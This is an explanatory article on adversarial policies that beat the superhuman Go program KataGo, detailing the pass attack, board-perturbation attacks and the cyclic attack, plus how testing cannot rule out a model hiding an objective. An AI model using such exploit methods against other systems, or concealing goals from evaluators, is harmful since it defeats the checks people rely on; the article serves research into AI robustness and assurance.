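# How weak players beat superhuman Go programs, and what this implies for judging AI systems by their behavior

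## What makes a Go program superhuman, and how is that shown?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays Go, an East Asian board game in which players surround territory. David Wu, an American computer scientist, released it in February 2019. Volunteers now lend the computers that train it, and many strong players practice with it, including the South Korean national team. It plays far better than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained small programs that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lose to amateurs. KataGo has a long and unusually rich record of good performance, so the result bears on how much such a record can show about an AI system that is better at its task than the people checking it.

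### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and each empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

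A group is alive, meaning permanently safe, if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A dead group can neither make two eyes nor break out, whatever its owner does. Players commonly leave its stones on the board because nobody gains by spending moves on them. Two enemy groups are in a race when they shut each other in and neither has two eyes. The group with fewer liberties usually dies first, so both players count liberties.

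Go bans repetition because some captures would let the opponent capture straight back and restore the earlier position, and the players could otherwise repeat this forever. The general form of the ban, the superko rule, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the scoring rules relevant here, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones enclose. White also gets points as compensation for moving second, 6.5 in Wang and colleagues' games.

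Human and computer Go treat dead stones differently. At the end of a game, two human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting; if they disagree, they play on or call a referee. Computer matches skip this step. Suppose White has walled off a corner with one hopeless black stone inside. Human players would remove the stone and give White the corner. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer Go, the empty points around the stone touch both colors and count for neither side unless White first plays the moves needed to capture it. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, which was also used in KataGo's training, the computer removes enemy stones inside a group's territory if the opponent could not capture that group even with unlimited moves in a row. All other stones stay on the board. One of the two attacks on KataGo in their paper depends on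 this difference between human and computer scoring.

### How self-play works

Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so no program can work out perfect play. KataGo is trained like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. It improves by self-play, which means playing a great many games against copies of itself.

The core of the program is a neural network that takes in a board position and gives two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each legal move, high for moves that look good. The value output estimates the chance of winning from that position. The program refines these quick guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each step, the program starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position,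 evaluates it with the network, and updates the average value estimates along the path.

The choice of path is where the two outputs meet. Standing at position $x$ on its own turn, the program follows the move $c$ for which

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

is largest. Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over everything searched so far beneath $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the policy output gives to $c$, $S$ counts the positions in the tree at and beneath a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second favors moves that the policy output likes and the search has so far neglected. On the opponent's turns the program follows the move that looks worst for itself, with a matching bonus for neglected replies.

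For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $S(x)$ is 101, so that the square root is 10. A favorite move with probability 0.6, an average value of 0.55 and 80 positions beneath it scores 0.55 + 6/81, or about 0.62. A second move, with probability 0.05 and a value of 0.50 after one evaluation, scores 0.50 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, so the search turns to it next. A third move with the same value but a probability of only 0.001 scores 0.505, so the search returns to it later, if at all. Which moves the program examines therefore depends heavily on the probabilities the network gave them at the start.

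When the search stops, the program picks its move at random, giving a higher probability to candidates beneath which it searched more positions. Go programmers measure search effort in visits per move, where a visit is roughly one walk down the tree. With one visit, the program does no search and plays directly from the policy output.

The network trains on every position from finished self-play games. Its policy output learns to match the search's move preferences, and its value output learns to predict who won. The next version of the network gives the search better starting guesses, the search improves on them, and the cycle repeats. In KataGo, the network also learns to predict things like which player will end up owning each point. These predictions speed up learning but play no part in choosing moves. Wu gave KataGo some hand-made inputs as well, such as a marker for stones that a well-known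 chasing sequence can capture.

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked (the 2022 network, from here on) had trained on 56.6 million self-play games, by their count, which took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a data-center graphics processor. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the figure for the same network at 21,681 days. They also mention that about 14% of KataGo's training games start from hand-picked positions that self-play would seldom reach, including a notoriously intricate opening sequence called the Flying Dagger, instead of from an empty board.

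### How strong is it?

Go programs overtook the best human players a decade ago. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie of China 3–0 the following year. The case for calling KataGo superhuman rests on its results against a later program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo beat both ELF OpenGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training. The 2022 KataGo network had more than 30 times as much training by either estimate.

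Wang and colleagues measured strength in Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a 400-point lead means about 91%. They rated the 2022 network through a chain of comparisons, without having it play leading professionals. The chain was anchored to the site goratings.org, where the top human was then rated 3,845.

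The estimate assumes that an early version of ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits per move, would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which gives it a rating of at least 4,245. The final version was about 150 points stronger, which puts it at 4,395. The best network from the original KataGo paper was slightly stronger than that final version at 1,600 visits, and Wang and colleagues assumed the two were equal at 80,000. They extrapolated that reducing the KataGo network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by about 834 points. The 2022 network with no search won 27 of 3,200 games against the older network at 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points lower still. Subtracting both differences from 4,395 leaves 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

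The paper's main text describes this no-search strength once as "competitive with top professionals" and once as comparable to a top-100 European player. The appendix it cites for both descriptions supports only the second. A player rated 2,738 should win fewer than one game in 500 against one rated 3,845. The appendix also reports rankings from KGS, an online Go server, where three no-search bots running a marginally weaker KataGo network ranked 31st to 35th, among humans whom the European Go Federation ranked anywhere from 6th to 78th. Wang and colleagues do not rely heavily on that comparison, because people play less seriously online, some cheat with AI help, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly and learn its habits.

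Search changes the picture quickly, as the estimates from the two papers show. (The first paper counts search in playouts, single walks down the tree, which for this purpose are close to visits.)

| Network and search per move | Estimated rating | Against human players |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no search | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 2022 network, 8 playouts | 3,063 | within the world's top 500 |
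| 2022 network, 512 playouts | 4,500 | over 600 points above the top player of the time |
| December 2023 network, 64 visits | 3,951 | 74 points above the highest rating on record |
| 2022 network, 4,096 visits | about 5,124 | over 1,200 points above that record |

Wang and colleagues set the superhuman threshold for the 2022 network at 128 playouts. Tseng and colleagues set it at 64 visits, but for a newer and stronger network, so the two thresholds are compatible. The second does not confirm the first, however, because Tseng and colleagues measured how much stronger their networks were than the 2022 network without search and added the difference to 2,738. Any error in the original chain therefore carries over into every row of the table. The margin at 64 visits is also thin, at 74 points above the best human rating ever recorded, which corresponds to an expected score of about 60% against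 a player with that rating.

The most obvious possible source of error is the anchor, because 20 wins in 20 games support, at the usual 95% confidence, only a winning rate above 83%. If the rate against the world's best player were 83% instead of the assumed 90%, every rating would fall by about 120 points. Play at 64 visits would then no longer count as superhuman, but play at 512 playouts and above still clearly would. The estimate also assumes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that Elo differences add up, so that if one program beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must beat the third by more. Most of the games connecting the ratings were between KataGo networks, which are closely related and play similarly. As a small check on the scale, Tseng and colleagues tested their own network, rated at about the level of a top professional, against strong professionals, and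 it won two of three games.

KataGo with a few hundred visits almost certainly plays normal games better than any person. The ratings could be off by hundreds of points, but KataGo's lead over the best human players at high visit counts is larger than that.

### The 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026, ten years after Lee's match with AlphaGo, world number one Shin Jin-seo of South Korea tested the gap directly by playing three games against KataGo in Seoul. He won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning that he began with two black stones already on the board. The organizers estimated this head start at about 18 points, and before the first move the broadcast's computer analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning.

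The time limits also favored Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could still consider some 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, which would be hundreds of times the 64-visit threshold if a variation is roughly comparable to a visit.

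Shin lost the first game. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* recounts that KataGo's second move was unconventional. Shin thought it lost KataGo perhaps a point, but he said it made a month of preparation useless. He later tried to split White's stones and failed, and he resigned after 245 moves. Two days later he won by 4.5 points. The players went through a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Shin then cut a large white group in two and survived the fight that followed. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points. The Korea Times reported that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

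This was ordinary strong play, with memorized openings, accurate reading and care with the lead. According to the Chinese account, the second game opened with the Flying Dagger, one of the positions that KataGo's training deliberately covers. So, like the ratings, the match is evidence about normal Go. With a two-stone handicap, the best human and KataGo at 20 seconds a move are close enough in strength that either could win a three-game match.

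Before the match, Shin said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He also said, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, that he had never beaten a comparably strong program in practice, even with two stones. Afterwards he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at that handicap. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the result suggests that KataGo's advantage in normal play is smaller than they believed.

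### Average case and worst case

Everything so far concerns average-case performance: how well a system does on typical inputs, which for a Go program means the positions and opponents it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how badly it can do on the inputs chosen to hurt it most. If $w(o)$ is the program's expected result against an opponent $o$, the first is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\,[\,w(o)\,],$$

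over some usual population $D$ of opponents, and the second is a minimum,

$$\min_{o\in O} w(o),$$

over every opponent in some set $O$. An average can be excellent while the minimum is terrible, provided that the opponents responsible for the minimum are rare in $D$ or absent from it.

The set $O$ needs limits, because a perfect player would beat anybody and make the worst case trivial. Tseng and colleagues propose a limit tied to human ability, calling a system human-robust if its worst-case performance is better than average human performance. In Go, that would mean the program never loses to an opponent in $O$ if an ordinary competent player would reliably have beaten that opponent by taking over for a few moves at the right time. By that standard, a program must be consistently superhuman, and a high rating is not enough. Wang and colleagues picked Go partly because they expected the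 two measures to be close there, since every opponent in training is trying to win.

Behavioral assurance is confidence in a system based on observing what it does, without a proof or an inspection of its internals. ELF OpenGo's 20 games, KataGo's ratings and Shin's match are all evidence of this kind. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the term mainly to tests of a model's behavior and to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They consider such evidence often adequate for moderate claims, such as that a system has a certain ability or keeps its errors within a specified bound. They object to using it to claim that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never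 had one. The limit also applies to systems that conceal nothing. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), testing an AI system can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none, whereas formal verification can sometimes prove this for traditional systems with a precise enough model.

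## How did researchers look for a way to beat KataGo?

Ordinary games may never include the opponent that brings out a program's worst case, so the researchers set out to create one. They kept KataGo, the victim, fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The idea came from work on simulated robots.

### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked virtual robots that compete in pairs in a physics simulator. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. In others, one robot takes penalty kicks against another, or two robots wrestle. An earlier team had trained these robots by self-play, against older versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

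Freezing the victim simplifies the problem a great deal. The next state of a game normally depends on what both players do. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ never changes, its actions become part of the adversary's surroundings:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a_\alpha$ and $a_v$ are the two players' actions, and $T$ gives the next state. This leaves a one-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) applies. The adversaries received a reward only for winning, and they trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

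The adversary in the running game never stood up or learned to block. It lay on the ground in odd positions, yet it won 86% of its games against the runner, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position instead. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%. So the adversary had been winning almost entirely because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, rather than by getting in the way.

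Strange behavior alone was not enough to win reliably. Robots that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the running and wrestling games, although they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shootouts. A humanoid wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary in that game learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but two others did better against it than against ordinary opponents. The adversary also needed enough joint positions to vary, and the method did poorly against four-legged wrestlers, whose simpler bodies gave it fewer.

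The team tried to fix this weakness by training the runner further against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But when the team trained new adversaries against the improved runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, using a different method: they lay where the runner would trip over them. A runner trained further against only the adversary also lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker.

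It was unclear how much of this would carry over to a program like KataGo. The robots were much less capable than people, a small change in how they moved could topple them, and they did not look ahead. KataGo, by contrast, is superhuman and can search.

### Searching with the victim's own policy

The second forerunner came partly from poker. Researchers there measure a policy's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against it beyond the game's fair value. In large games nobody can calculate this exactly. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore trained an opponent to come as close as possible to the best one. If $a$ is the opponent that training finds, then

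$$\min_{o\in O} w(o)\le w(a),$$

so the victim's worst-case result is at least as bad as its result against $a$. The bound runs in one direction only. If the training finds nothing, a stronger attack may still exist.

Timbers and colleagues used an adversary that chose its moves by tree search. Whenever the search reached the victim's turn, it used the victim's own policy to choose the move. They first tried this in games where the right answer was known. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the adversary played four very simple players, such as one that always raises, and earned between 89% and 100% of what a perfect opponent would have earned against them.

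They then attacked a copy of AlphaZero at Go. Wang and colleagues cite win rates of 90% against the copy without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The second result would be important if the copy had clearly been superhuman, but nobody had tested this private copy against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with people through chains of other programs, and got ratings from 3,174 to 3,813. The world's top player was then rated 3,845. Another chain, through AlphaGo, put it slightly above Lee Sedol. The copy might have been superhuman or only as strong as a strong professional.

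### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches. During a game, their adversary can only place stones or pass. It also has gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access. The victim stays fixed, as programs usually do after release.

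The adversary's network started from random weights, partly because the access rule didn't allow reading the victim's weights, which copying them would require. Starting from random weights also made training less likely to produce just another strong Go player. The network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the 2022 network, and it took about 2% as much computation to evaluate a position.

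KataGo learns from both sides of its self-play games. The adversary played against the victim and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. If it had also trained on the victim's moves, it would have learned to imitate the victim.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from what it would play itself, because the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did this would not set a trap that it could see through, even if the victim would fall for it. Wang and colleagues therefore used the victim's network to choose the victim's replies in the search, as Timbers and colleagues had done.

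Suppose, for example, that a trap gives the adversary a 95% chance of winning unless the victim finds one particular reply, after which the chance is 5%. A normal search assumes good replies, so with enough effort it settles near 5% and rejects the move. Now suppose that the victim's policy output gives the saving reply a probability of only 4%. A search that draws replies from that output arrives at

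$$0.04\times0.05+0.96\times0.95\approx0.91,$$

and the trap becomes the move to play. On its own turns, the adversary still weighs moves by the same kind of formula as KataGo. Its averages leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move, a kind on which its network has had no training.

The sampling version of the search assumes the victim will play the move it would choose before searching. It therefore predicts a victim without search almost perfectly but underestimates one that searches. The recursive version runs the victim's entire search every time the victim is to move inside the adversary's search. This is much more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary would need roughly 4,096 times as much computation.

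The extra accuracy can matter a lot. Against the 2022 network at 8 visits, Wang and colleagues' first adversary, trained only against victims without search, won 15% of its games with sampling and 88% with recursive search. At 16 visits, even the recursive version won only 8%. Recursion didn't improve their later and stronger adversary, which produced the cyclic attack, in tests up to 128 victim visits, so they could rely on sampling, which takes less computation. A third variant also copied the way KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected boards, but this took more computation without winning more games.

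The adversary started from nothing, so it needed a way to learn from an opponent that always beat it. KataGo's side predictions, such as who will own each point, helped because the adversary could learn from them even in games it lost. Training against a curriculum of progressively stronger victims also helped. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, and the first adversary began with checkpoint 127 of 505. It moved to a later checkpoint each time its win rate passed 50%, and reached the 2022 network after five changes of opponent. The run that produced the cyclic attack had 28 stages. It started with a much weaker network, worked up to the 2022 network without search, and then faced that network with increasing amounts of search, ending at 131,072 visits. Once the victim began to search, the adversary had to win 75% of games before moving on.

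### When is a win an exploit?

A program that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that somebody could find a far more efficient way to train such a program. They thought this might be an important result, but they would have hesitated to call it an attack. They therefore recorded how much computation the adversary used in training and in play, which ruled out the trivial approach of training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply than its opponent.

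The researchers also looked for non-transitivity, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player (here, a human amateur), and that player beats the adversary. General skill cannot explain this pattern, because an adversary that won by being better at Go should have beaten the amateur easily too.

Amateurs beat the first adversary, even though its results against KataGo would give it a superhuman Elo rating. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network playing without search, which would normally mean a lead of about 1,200 points. Adding that to the network's estimated rating of 2,738 gives the adversary about 3,950, roughly 100 points above the best human player of the time.

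### The pass attack

Training that first adversary took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the low-end estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. It learned from about 92,000 games, less than 0.2% as many as KataGo did.

In a typical game, the adversary walls off one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human would consider the game over, with KataGo far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under computer scoring, the adversary's corner counts in full, but KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the dead stones it never captured.

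Wang and colleagues examined 250 games, in which KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, almost exactly the true rate, so the outcome was not inherently hard for a neural network to predict. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged these positions because nothing like them came up in its self-play.

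To check whether any messy play would have worked as well as the trained adversary, the researchers tested hand-written strategies that passed whenever passing would win. The best of these played random moves around the edge of the board, and it won 45% of games as White against the 2022 network without search. Most wins by such strategies came from White's compensation points, and the strategies almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either color, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network, checkpoint 127, did much worse against simple strategies. Without search, it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

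However, letting KataGo search even a little largely removed the flaw, and at 32 visits or more the adversary could not exploit the 2022 network at all. Giving the adversary more search did not help. KataGo is not superhuman with so little search, so the attack had not yet beaten a superhuman program.

### Was it only a scoring trick?

The pass attack also met an objection about the rules. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody normally scores a game of Go with dead stones still on the board, and that the adversary still loses to KataGo when the game is judged realistically. Others guessed that KataGo passed early because its training or settings made it behave like a polite human player who does not drag out a finished game.

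Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under the rules it had been trained and configured to use. KataGo has optional settings for human-style play, including one that encourages friendly passing, but the researchers had switched them off. KataGo's training varies the rules from game to game, and the network receives the current rules as an input. All the rule sets it supports score the board automatically. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that the exact rules in these matches made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% ignoring differences that should not matter here. Even 2% of KataGo's training games would be more than a million.

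The reply rules out the politeness theory, because KataGo had the information it needed to determine that passing would lose, and it passed anyway. But Lan and colleagues were right that the mistake reveals little about its skill at the game people actually play. By human standards KataGo had won these games easily, and it failed only to make the captures that a computer scorer requires. That should count as a real failure for someone who wants to know whether a program reliably does what its designers set it to do, though a Go player looking for weaknesses in its play might reasonably ignore it.

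### Altering the position instead

Lan and colleagues used a different attack, which avoids the scoring question. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program then missed an obvious move. The attack doesn't involve playing a game against the program.

The difficulty lay in defining a stone that makes no difference. They used a strong Go program with 800 simulations per move as an examiner (a simulation is roughly a visit). Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning from position $s$, and let $F(s,a)$ be the position after adding stone $a$ without changing whose turn it is. The stone counts as meaningless if

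$$|V(s)-V(F(s,a))|\le\eta$$

for some small threshold $\eta$. They allowed such stones only inside areas that one side already controlled, where a person could easily check that they were pointless. An attack succeeded if the program chose a sound move in the original position but, in the altered one, chose a move that lowered the examiner's estimate by a large amount. The examiner could be fooled by the extra stones too, so they also made it consider the best move from the original position.

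By adding two stones, the researchers found such a failure in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tried against KataGo with 50 simulations. Against networks without search, the success rate was above 90%. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. In one example, KataGo kills a large white group with a single move. After the researchers add one stone near the top left corner and another on the bottom edge, it rescues four of its own stones instead and lets the group live. The extra stones lowered the policy output's probability for the killing move so much that a search of 50 simulations did not reveal how good the move was.

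Wang and colleagues considered this kind of attack unrealistic. An attacker who can place stones for the opponent has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so in the altered game its input shows that it has just played a pointless stone, which it would rarely do. The 50 simulations used are also a modest amount of search, below both estimates of the superhuman threshold for KataGo, although Lan and colleagues describe that level as superhuman, citing another program.

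Lan and colleagues' examples are clear blunders however the game is scored, but they depend on interfering with the board. The pass attack uses only legal play, but its wins depend on how the computer scores the game. Neither attack had beaten KataGo in an ordinary game at a clearly superhuman level of search.

### A ban on passing

The pass attack was easy to block. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that, after the search, it gives passing a probability of zero if it has any legal move outside its own completely safe territory. They judged safety by the same test that the scoring rules use. They also stopped KataGo from playing inside such territory, because when it could not pass it might otherwise fill in its own liberties and eventually lose the stones.

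The first adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games, which confirmed that KataGo had been losing because it passed early. The ban only slightly weakened KataGo in normal play. Without search, the patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, and with 2,048 visits it won 461, a drop of roughly 30 Elo points. The patched network was less pleasant to play against, because it kept playing long after a game was decided.

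The ban also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, opposing groups are locked together so that moving first is fatal for either side. If nothing else on the board needs attention, the right move is to pass, which the patched program cannot do. In a position that Wang and colleagues show, the unpatched 2022 network with 128 visits passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays into the standoff, has its stones captured, and loses by 25.5.

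They found this by accident, while training an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. The adversary learned to beat the patched program by setting up one seki after another, but it lost to the unpatched program, which could still pass.

The team applied the patch to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack", according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of sample games from FAR AI, the research organization behind much of the work. They then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, again from random weights, and it learned to capture large rings of KataGo's stones. This cyclic attack needed no early pass, worked with or without the patch, and still won most games when KataGo searched far more than it needs to for superhuman play.

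## How does the cyclic attack win, and can people use it?

Wang and colleagues trained the original cyclic adversary for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 processor. That is over 100 times as much compute as they used for the pass adversary, and about 14% of the low-end estimate for training KataGo's 2022 network. The cyclic adversary plays badly for most of a game and falls far behind, then captures a group so large that KataGo cannot make up the loss.

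### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, annotated a typical game for the paper and for *Game analysis*, a page on the team's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the ban on passing switched on. A slightly earlier version of the adversary played White with 600 visits.

White opened with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also have been well ahead. At move 20, White began building a small group in one quarter of the board. The group's shape, called a square four, normally counts as dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the center to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that leaving Black the center helped White later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

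At move 74, White started to use its dead stones. Over the next hundred-odd moves, it surrounded the black stones that enclosed them. By then these black stones formed a cyclic group, a chain that looped around the white stones and joined up with itself. White's stones inside and outside the ring together cut it off from the rest of Black's position.

White captures a ring in this situation by filling all its liberties, inside and outside, before Black saves it. Black can usually save it by connecting it to another group, capturing some of the white stones around it, or making two eyes. In this game, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move at move 189 and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere. The ring could no longer escape, and White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

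An amateur would have checked the ring long before that. Players learn early to check whether a cut-off group has two eyes and, if it doesn't, to count its liberties. Black was so far ahead that it could have played an extra defensive move with almost no risk to its win. Pelrine thought that the saving moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them too.

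The attack sometimes fails, and the failures show how it works. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo escape, sometimes because its search predicted KataGo's replies from the policy output alone and so expected no defense. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the threat, but most of these moves would also have been normal ways to finish a game it was winning.

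### The false estimate

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the capture. By then the ring has usually been impossible to save for several moves.

The estimate helps to explain why KataGo ignores easy rescues. Suppose the network treats the ring as safe and gives Black a 99.5% chance of winning after a move elsewhere and 99.4% after a defensive move. The search then won't favor the defensive move, because it seems to protect a group that is already safe. The estimates are all badly wrong, but KataGo's choice depends on the small differences between them. A person unsure about the ring would probably defend it to be safe.

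Some games are less orderly. In one, the 2022 network played White with 4,096 visits and no ban on passing. It estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248 and below 1% on its next turn. The estimate rose above 99% at move 254, fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and dropped below 1% again at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. These swings came during a ko fight, in which the rule against repeating a position forces each player to play elsewhere before recapturing a single stone. The adversary's estimates over the same moves were less extreme and changed much more slowly.

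Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's estimates with the actual results over many games at 4,096 visits. In games the adversary won, the estimates were much less accurate than in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves from the end.

### How often the attack wins

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests against the 2022 network.

| KataGo's search per move | Ban on passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
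|---|---|---|---|
| None | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 visits | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 visits | off | 50 | 72% |

The two results at 4,096 visits are the most important because KataGo with that much search is far stronger than any human in normal play, and each result rests on about 1,000 games. They also rule out the ban on passing as the source of the weakness. Wang and colleagues had trained the adversary against KataGo with the ban in place, so it might have learned to exploit some odd behavior that the ban caused, but it did slightly better when they removed the ban.

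The last two rows are less precise. At 95% confidence, 36 wins in 50 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. The drop from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance. Extra search clearly helps KataGo, but it still lost more often than it won with ten million visits per move. At that setting, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move in its games against professionals.

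The 82% win rate may understate KataGo's vulnerability. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, but Pelrine found that it had reached a winning position in five of those nine before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues reran the adversary on these five positions, this time having it simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy output. It found the right move in two of the positions with 10 simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. If it had gone on to win all five games, its win rate would have been 92%.

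Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. More search of the usual kind brought no further gain and perhaps a small loss, so the adversary does not seem to win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a large margin. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on *Cyclic attack*, another page on the team's website, most of its wins are by more than 100 points, and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5. A full board has 361 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap, and it gets either an enormous capture or almost nothing. It builds rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines.

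### Why more search is not enough

KataGo would never make a mistake if it could search every line to the end of the game, but in practice it has to stop at unfinished positions and rely on its network to evaluate them. If the network misjudges the ring as safe, it evaluates nearly all of these positions as wins for KataGo. The search corrects the error only when it reaches positions where the ring has been captured, or is so close to capture that the network evaluates it correctly.

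Those positions may be hard for the search to reach. Suppose that at each step one visit in ten follows the critical move. Then one visit in a million gets six moves along the critical line, and one in a hundred million gets eight. Real searches shift their effort as they go, so the proportions are never this regular, but a trap two moves deeper can still take many times as much search to detect.

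As it trained, the adversary learned to set traps that KataGo had to spot further in advance. Wang and colleagues studied sample games from different stages of this training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was attacking large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings, and leaving many of its own stones in atari around them. KataGo could usually save the group until the move before the capture. These attacks worked well against networks without search and almost never against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. Towards the end of training, it began to regularly produce rings that were doomed several moves before they were captured.

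To measure this, the team took 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 that the final version had won against KataGo with ten million. In each, they counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Selection could explain part of the difference, since KataGo with ten million visits would tend to win the games with shallower traps. But the adversary won most of its games at that setting, so Wang and colleagues think the effect is small.

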